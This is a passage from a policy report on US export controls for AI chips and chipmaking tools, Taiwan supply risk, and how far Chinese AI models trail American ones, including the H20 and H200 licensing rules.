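TSMC's total capital spending for 2026 could reach $64 billion. At that rate, the Arizona project would equal about four years of the company's worldwide investment. But TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, and usually introduces its newest processes there first. The Arizona factories make a complete loss of supply less likely, but they do not end the dependence on Taiwan.

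### What would happen if Taiwan stopped producing?

If an earthquake, a blockade or a war interrupted production in Taiwan, Nvidia would lose most of its logic dies and nearly all of its packaging. Korean memory makers could keep producing HBM, but there would be few places to join it to a processor. Intel packages some of its own advanced chips in New Mexico and might take on part of the work, though moving an existing Nvidia design to Intel's packaging method would take time.

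China would lose less because it has much less to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that about 990,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 could have memory made in China, and SMIC makes most of their logic dies. Together, these chips would have about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s, an amount Nvidia produces in eight days. If Nvidia's supply stopped, Huawei could still keep producing about that much computing power each year.

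The American lead in new chips could therefore disappear within months, but the lead in installed computing power would last much longer. Applying Epoch AI's national shares to Stanford HAI's worldwide total gives about 12 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.7 million for China. Using only domestic parts, Chinese companies, including Huawei's smaller rivals, might add 600,000 a year, and at that pace China would need about 17 years to reach the current American total.

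That is only a rough guide, because Chinese output is growing. Under a deliberately optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, which would close the gap almost immediately. But the memory maker CXMT relies on Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and a war over Taiwan would probably cut off new machines and spare parts. A shorter interruption, or one caused by an earthquake, would leave China freer to expand.

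### How American law applies to foreign factories

If most of the manufacturing is foreign, Washington needs a way to stop foreign companies from selling to China. One long-standing method is the *de minimis* rule, which applies US export law to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, in which case the rule would not cover it.

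The foreign direct product rule looks instead at how a product was made. Suppose a start-up in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to manufacture it in Taiwan. No American company is selling anything, and nothing passes through the United States. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the tests that bring the chip under American law all the same:

1. **Production.** The chip must be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on it. One essential machine derived from American technology is enough, whichever country built the machine, and testing equipment counts.
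2. **Type of product.** The version of the rule for advanced computing covers AI chips above BIS's thresholds and computers that contain them. The start-up's chip is fast enough to qualify.
3. **Destination or customer.** Most versions apply only to certain countries or companies, and only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, where the product is going.
4. **Licence.** Falling under American law does not by itself mean that a sale needs permission. BIS's other rules settle that, and they require a licence here because the customer has its headquarters in China.

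If TSMC went ahead without a licence, it would break American law. It has good reason to comply, since BIS could cut it off from American tools and software, and its most valuable customers are American.

BIS began using the rule heavily against Chinese companies in May 2020, with a version aimed at Huawei. The second test does not apply to Huawei, so even an ordinary product can need a licence. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over hard drives it had sold to Huawei. By October 2026 the regulation contained 11 versions of the rule, according to *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters.

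In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the AI chip version of the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license AI chips globally. The Trump administration declined to enforce that plan and repealed most of it in November 2026. But it kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Most sales to friendly countries still need no licence, but because the chips are under American jurisdiction wherever they are, BIS can attach conditions to their later use, as it has now done for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

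### The December 2024 rules on chipmaking tools

Chipmaking machines were harder to control because a toolmaker in the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could design and build one without relying directly on American technology. BIS also found that Chinese factories were still buying foreign-made tools that used American technology in their production or components.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore added a test based on what a machine contains. Suppose a South Korean company builds an advanced etching machine with its own designs and software, but uses a small control chip that a German factory made with an American deposition tool. Because the chip was made with American technology, its presence is enough to bring the etching machine under the rule.

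Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains at least one chip, and American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS presumes any chip was made with one. BIS treats a chip in a listed machine as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The test covers packaging as well as fabrication, so a chip made without American tools would still count if its packager had used one. AI Frontiers concludes that the rules effectively cover the entire supply chain outside China.

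BIS applied the new test in two ways. One version covers the most advanced tools going to China, Macau or any other country in Group D:5. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular organisations on the Entity List. There were 16 of these organisations at first, and Hamamoto found the same number in October 2026. BIS also abolished the 25 percent minimum for covered tools that contain an American chip.

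### Who is exempt?

BIS then exempted many of the companies the new test would otherwise have covered. A company that ships advanced tools to China from any of 33 listed countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, needs no American licence under the countrywide rule. The exemption does not apply if the company has its headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country. A Japanese toolmaker shipping from a factory in Malaysia could still need a licence, because Malaysia is not on the list.

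The official reason is that these governments belong to international export-control arrangements and have the legal power to restrict the tools themselves. Japan, for example, added advanced chipmaking equipment to its own control list in July 2023. AI Frontiers gives more weight to lobbying, and reports that Japan pressed Washington to keep CXMT off the Entity List on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which it says earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. Both explanations can be true, since a government with its own export law and a large company to protect has good reason to ask for an exemption and some means of getting one.

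South Korea and Taiwan are not among the 33. Their companies can still be exempt from the countrywide rule if their governments put the same tools on their own control lists and apply the same policy to licence applications. Taiwan is already moving closer to American law on chips and servers. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan's economy ministry plans to align its export rules with the foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington.

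### Where Washington needs consent

American authority is strongest over finished chips. The advanced computing rule has no exemption for Japan or any other ally, and BIS can tell a foreign foundry in some detail how to treat its customers. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to do so when BIS has not approved the designer. It also affects packaging companies. South Korea's *Electronic Times* reported fears that the change would hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms, which had used a faster route for foreign designers' orders.

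However, the United States cannot always enforce its export controls, even where it has jurisdiction. American law already applied to TSMC when it illicitly made dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS relies on companies to check who their customers are, and on foreign governments to help when a customer lies.

Washington has left more of the decision about tools to its allies. They agreed to restrict the most advanced machines, but AI Frontiers notes that the informal agreements behind the exemptions still allow Dutch and Japanese companies to sell some older immersion DUV machines to China. Japanese law also gives Tokyo less power than Washington has to single out particular foreign customers, so an American decision to list CXMT would not automatically stop a Japanese company from supplying it.

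BIS could take the Netherlands and Japan off the list of exempt countries by changing its own regulation. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports strong Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would force Commerce to extend American controls to allies that do not match them. ASML could not easily escape such controls by redesigning its machines, because it would need control chips from a factory with no American tools. But the United States could not easily carry out a threat to cut ASML off, because Intel's factories, TSMC's Arizona site and every plant that makes Nvidia's most advanced logic dies need ASML's machines.

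Getting allies' consent also takes time. According to AI Frontiers, American officials signalled for nine months that controls on memory were coming, and Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. The commentary recommends putting speed ahead of full agreement with allies. That is reasonable for finished chips and memory, where a sudden rule can stop the next shipment. It is riskier for chipmaking tools, because a machine in a Chinese factory needs years of spare parts and repairs, and Washington depends on Dutch and Japanese officials to monitor much of that trade.

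## Does more computing power mean better AI?

The case for the export controls links hardware to AI, and AI to national power, in four steps:

1. The quality of a country's AI depends on how much computing power its developers have.
2. Computing power depends on chips, memory and tools that China cannot make in large quantities.
3. Keeping that hardware from China therefore slows Chinese AI.
4. The delay is worth having, for military and economic reasons.

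McGuire gives a strong version of the first premise, arguing that computing power is the only foundation of the American lead and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The second premise is about factories, and Huawei's output, at under 4 percent of Nvidia's, supports it for now. The first and third are harder to judge because Chinese developers with far less hardware keep releasing models only months behind the best American ones.

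### What the delay is for

When BIS announced the first controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips to build military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That goal helps explain why the controls cover chips whose main customers are commercial AI companies.

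The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, counts at least two American military operations with confirmed use of AI, in Venezuela and Iran. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. Neither source shows how much a delay of some months would weaken China's military. An army can use last year's model and needs far fewer chips than a company like Alibaba, with hundreds of millions of users, so the controls may well affect it less.

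The economic argument is mostly about how widely a country can use AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a larger stock of chips would give the United States an advantage in transforming its economy even if Chinese models were just as good. American companies currently earn much more from AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices in China may account for part of the gap. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter export controls and argues that a large American lead by 2028 would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

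### How much computing power goes into a model

According to McGuire, the computing power developers use to train their best models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs and that a leading model might need millions by 2030.

Epoch AI's data on individual models provide a rough check on McGuire's figure. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 24 times as many operations to train as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier. That is growth of just under four times a year, close to McGuire's figure. But the same data show that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its quality. The last column below is Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score.

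| Model | Released | Training operations (trillion trillion) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was trained with a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher. GPT-5 used about an eighth as much as Grok 4 and beat it. DeepSeek-R1 used little more than a hundredth as much as Grok 3 and equalled it, but these training figures make R1 look more efficient than it is. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and the figures leave out the computing power it uses each time it runs.

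So the first premise is false if it means that a larger training run always produces a better model. The weaker claim that more computing power gives a better model when the methods are the same is better supported. Efficient methods do not obviously favour the country with fewer chips, because a company with more chips can use the same methods. But they reduce the computing power needed to reach any particular level of ability, which helps whoever is behind.

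Training the final model also uses only part of the computing power a developer needs. If an H100 reaches 40 percent of its maximum 16-bit speed during training, a cluster of 10,000 could train Kimi K2 Thinking in about 12 days and Grok 4 in four years. China has well over a million H100-equivalents, easily enough for a run of Kimi's size. Developers need the rest for experiments, failed attempts, and serving users. AI agents add to the demand because they work on a task for hours and produce a great deal of text.

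ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the original version of the RAND essay, compares computing power to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make one excellent product, but not many copies of it. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the 400,000 chips Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's. But they doubted that these chips would produce a leading model, because dozens of developers share them, many of the chips are used to serve users, and large Huawei clusters have used their chips inefficiently.

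Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called the shortage its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. That paper attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training budget. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. David Feith, in testimony to Congress in June 2026, cited similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

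Such statements could be excuses for weak results or pleas for state support. DeepSeek's is more credible than most because it appears in a technical paper and explains a specific fault in the company's own product.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful public measurement covering several fields comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the best American models.

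To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than 12 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models over time and measured the gap between the lines in months.

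The size of the gap varied greatly by subject:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, and is not disinterested. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on their answers.

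Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In cybersecurity, the best of them performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and was still somewhat longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks.

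A shorter lag does not always mean that the follower is catching up. At the end of 2025, the best American model was almost nine points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch AI's index. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been eight points, but only four months, behind the best closed models. The best models had been improving by 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. One explanation is that American models began to improve faster, so the same difference in ability represented less time.

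Percentages make the gap look smaller still. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reports Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 percent for March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent in October. These numbers are hard to interpret because two models that both score close to 100 percent on the easier tests will have similar averages even when one is much better at hard tasks. On a rating scale where the leading models score about 1,500, a difference of 2.7 percent would be 40 points, enough for the better model to win about 56 percent of contests against the other.

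How well Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with American models depends on the test. After its release in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and interfaces, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in cybersecurity. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models.

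The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests measured maximum ability, not what an ordinary customer could do. The tests were also few and covered a single field. Still, a model that is months behind is already good enough for some security purposes. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which suggests it could break into small, poorly defended networks on its own.

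### Why the model gap is smaller than the hardware gap

A sevenfold difference in installed computing power sounds too large to go with a lag of eight months. With such rapid growth, though, the two figures fit together quite well. If the United States has G times as much computing power as China, and the computing power behind leading models grows g-fold each year, then Chinese models are behind by

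L = log G / log g years

With G at 7 and g at 4.2, the lag is about 16 months. But methods also improve, and Epoch AI's earlier research on language models found that the computing power needed for a given result fell by roughly two-thirds a year. If both countries benefit equally, effective computing power grows closer to 12.6-fold a year, and the lag falls to about nine months. Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, gives almost the same figures, with seven times the computing power and a lead of six to nine months.

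The calculation treats each country as one company, but *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that many companies share the chips on both sides. If Lin is right that individual American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, the same formula gives a lag of 11 to 22 months. Chinese developers would then be doing better than the formula predicts, and something other than hardware would have to make up the difference.

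One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It saves the weaker developer much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. In 2026 federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also pointed to efficiency as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly accused Moonshot of training on Anthropic's models, and The Decoder sees some support for this in Kimi K3's cybersecurity results. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which limit the hacking answers a developer can collect for training. However, the results would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

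Open publication also helps rivals, because a method that took one laboratory months of computing time to find may take another days to copy from a paper. American laboratories can learn from Chinese companies in the same way, since those companies publish many of their best models.

Chip supply also takes time to affect AI models. A model released in 2026 depends on chips its developer bought over several years. For Chinese companies, these include Nvidia chips from before the tightest controls, and they have added to them by smuggling chips and renting others abroad. The shortage should hurt more as those older chips supply a smaller share of the computing power a leading model needs. If today's gap in annual output, roughly 25 to 1, became the gap in usable computing power, the formula would give a lag of about 15 months.

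Past warnings of this kind have not yet come true, but neither have predictions of Chinese parity. The RAND essay predicted that China would match American models during 2025, and by Epoch AI's measure it did not. There is also no clear sign that the lag has grown since 2023. The controls have more clearly raised costs. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies paid about 60 percent more for computing power in 2025 than they would have without controls. The third premise is therefore well supported as a claim about cost, but much less so as a claim about the quality of China's best models.

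### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions:

- **Delayed effects of the chip shortage.** The lag grows over the next few years at most Chinese developers, first in work that needs the most computing power.
- **Rented computing power.** Developers that depend on overseas data centres slow down soon after losing access, while those with enough chips at home do not.
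- **Distillation.** Progress slows when American companies protect their models' answers better, even at developers with plenty of chips.
- **Efficient methods.** Chinese models keep pace despite losing both, and do as well on private tests as on public ones.

A pause at the leading American laboratories would also help show how much China's AI progress depends on the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, distinguish China's home-grown abilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, they should slow down as they approach the paused laboratories' level, but if their progress is mostly home-grown, they should catch up and pass it.

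Two of these tests began in late 2026. American developers had improved their defences against distillation, and the new rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. A week later, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on the distillation safeguards and said the data-centre rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. It says the model's new design makes it as good as models about three or four times its size.

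Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. On its usual schedule, a successor to Kimi K3 would be due around January 2027. A long delay would support the third premise, but Moonshot also faces the distillation safeguards at the same time. Showing whether the safeguards or the lost computing power caused the delay would require a comparison with developers that have enough chips in China.

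## How are AI chips controlled, and which ones may China buy?

The controls' effect on Chinese developers depends first on which chips they cover, and Washington has changed that several times. As of December 2026, Chinese companies can buy most slower chips without a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case for a middle group that includes Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024 and has the same logic die as the H100. It reviews applications for anything faster, such as the B300, with a presumption of denial. Beijing also limits what Chinese companies may import, and its limits on the H200 have lately mattered more than Washington's.

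### The 2022 rule and Nvidia's answer to it

In October 2022, BIS required a licence only for chips that were both fast and able to exchange at least 600 billion bytes a second with other chips. The second condition limited the rule to chips suited to large clusters and excluded gaming processors.

BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

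TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so it counts as two operations. Chipmakers already count both in the speeds they publish, which means that TPP is simply the published speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several formats, BIS uses the one that gives the highest result. It ignores the extra speed that some chips reach when half of the numbers are zeros.

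Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it uses, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 billion bytes a second or more. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 billion, so the rule narrowly covered it.

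Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It cut their links to 400 billion bytes a second but did not change the speed that counts towards TPP. The H800 had more than three times the TPP limit but was still legal to sell because its links were too slow to meet the second condition. Slower links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, but software can make up for part of the delay. DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, using methods that kept the chips computing while data moved between them.

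### Performance density

A year later BIS dropped the condition about links and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split a fast chip into smaller ones that each fell below the speed limit, and a customer could link them together. An H100 cut into four would give chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, under the old limit, but with the same performance density as the H100.

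Under the October 2023 thresholds, a chip sold for data centres needs a licence for China if any of these is true:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density at least 1.6;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 3.2.

Only the first test applies to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The table applies the measures to Nvidia's published specifications.

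| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The A800 and H800 were now well over the limits, so Nvidia designed the H20, which falls just under both limits. Its TPP is 2,368 against a limit of 2,400, and its density is 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. The H20 uses the same full-size Hopper die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. Using such a large die for a slow chip is expensive, but it helps keep the density down.

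### Why a speed limit let the H20 through

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's speed but 19 percent more memory bandwidth. BIS had put no limit on a finished chip's memory bandwidth, and its later HBM controls cover only memory sold separately.

The H20's faster memory makes it a better chip than the H100 for some work. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 billion bytes, and the chip has to read all of them from memory to write one token for one user. The H20 reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so it can do this 57 times a second, while the H100 can do it only 48 times. Memory speed is the limit because each token takes only about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second if its memory were fast enough.

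The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many users together, because a chip can then read the model from memory once for all of them. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations raise those numbers, because each user's text takes up its own memory, which the chip must also read. The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training and at reading long requests.

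The 2023 thresholds therefore limited training fairly well but limited the use of finished models poorly. This weakness mattered more from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and developers began to use much more computing power to generate long answers. According to Blablová and Rahman, China legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, most of them designed to fit under the thresholds.

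### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, the government notified Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, but did not publish a new threshold. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

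The policy lasted about three months, until the administration said in July that it would grant licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had published no regulation requiring it. The payment's legal basis was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars BIS from charging for a licence.

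By then Beijing had started to discourage purchases. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, and in September they told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another of Nvidia's chips for China. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025 because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

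Nvidia also wanted to sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip with roughly half the speed of a B300. Its TPP would have been about 27,000, more than eleven times the H20's. Trump declined to allow the sale. The H200 was the compromise, and McGuire points out that it beats the B30A on one measure, memory bandwidth, by 20 percent.

### The terms for the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent cut. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. The rule still requires a licence but allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

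Those limits are well above the H200's TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. They are much closer to the MI325X's figures, about 20,900 and 6 trillion. The B30A would exceed the TPP limit. This is the first published threshold for finished chips to include memory bandwidth, but the limit of 6.5 trillion is far too high to have stopped the H20.

An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to qualify:

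- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States.
- **American supply.** The sale may not delay any American order, or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers with similar or better chips.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check each shipment there. It may test a sample of the chips.
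- **Customers.** The buyer must screen its own users and prevent unauthorised remote access, and military uses remain off limits. The application must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- **Availability.** The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

Two of these conditions rule out another chip made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were. A new chip of this kind would not have been on sale in the United States in January 2026, and its volume cap would be zero because it would have no American shipments.

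The government collects the 25 percent payment as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional problem with taxing exports. The payment is not in the BIS rule, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that applications to ship these chips to China from any country other than the United States still face a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip must first enter the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff and the laboratory tests it, and then be exported from there.

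The rule is also limited to users located in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial, and BIS's November 2026 rule adds restrictions on renting such chips from others.

### How many H200s has China received?

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Beijing was much less willing to allow the purchases. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS released its rule, quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

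The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, which in practice meant Hong Kong. Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware notes in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling.

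That many chips are reportedly waiting there, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The story also says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that smaller numbers had arrived by indirect routes. An earlier report in The Information said that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running finished models.

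Nvidia's reported sales are lower than the stockpile would suggest. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would buy 80,000 to 120,000 H200s at $20,000 to $30,000 each, while the 600,000 reported by Reuters would have cost at least $12 billion. Nvidia may have sold most of them in earlier quarters, it may not yet count them as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

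| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million |
| American allowances, ten buyers | up to 1 million |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's possible total approvals, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's sales to China, August to October 2026 | roughly 80,000 to 120,000 |
| Reported deliveries to the mainland | about 10,000 each to several companies |

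If "several" means five, the mainland has received about 50,000 H200s through official channels. Each counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in all, so these deliveries added less than 2 percent. If there are 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and Beijing lets them in, they would add about 21 percent.

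The $2.4 billion from China was a little over 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. McGuire estimates that China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue before the controls.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The statement about shipments is stronger evidence of a halt than the forecast, which would mean little on its own. Nvidia's August outlook had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but the $2.4 billion came in during the quarter it covered.

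### What McGuire's scenario got wrong

McGuire used the sale of three million H200s in 2026 as an illustration of what large-scale sales would do, not as a forecast. In that scenario, China would gain more computing power in one year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally and each put its 2026 and 2027 purchases in a single data centre, all four data centres would be larger than any operating in December 2025.

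McGuire's figure of three million H200s was not far-fetched when he wrote, since Reuters reported that same month that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. But the later January rule limited shipments to China to half the number of H200s already shipped to American customers, so Nvidia would first have had to ship six million to Americans. By McGuire's production figures, Nvidia made at most about 3.2 million Hopper chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025 combined. The cap must therefore be well below half of that, or 1.6 million, because many of those chips were not H200s and many went to other countries.

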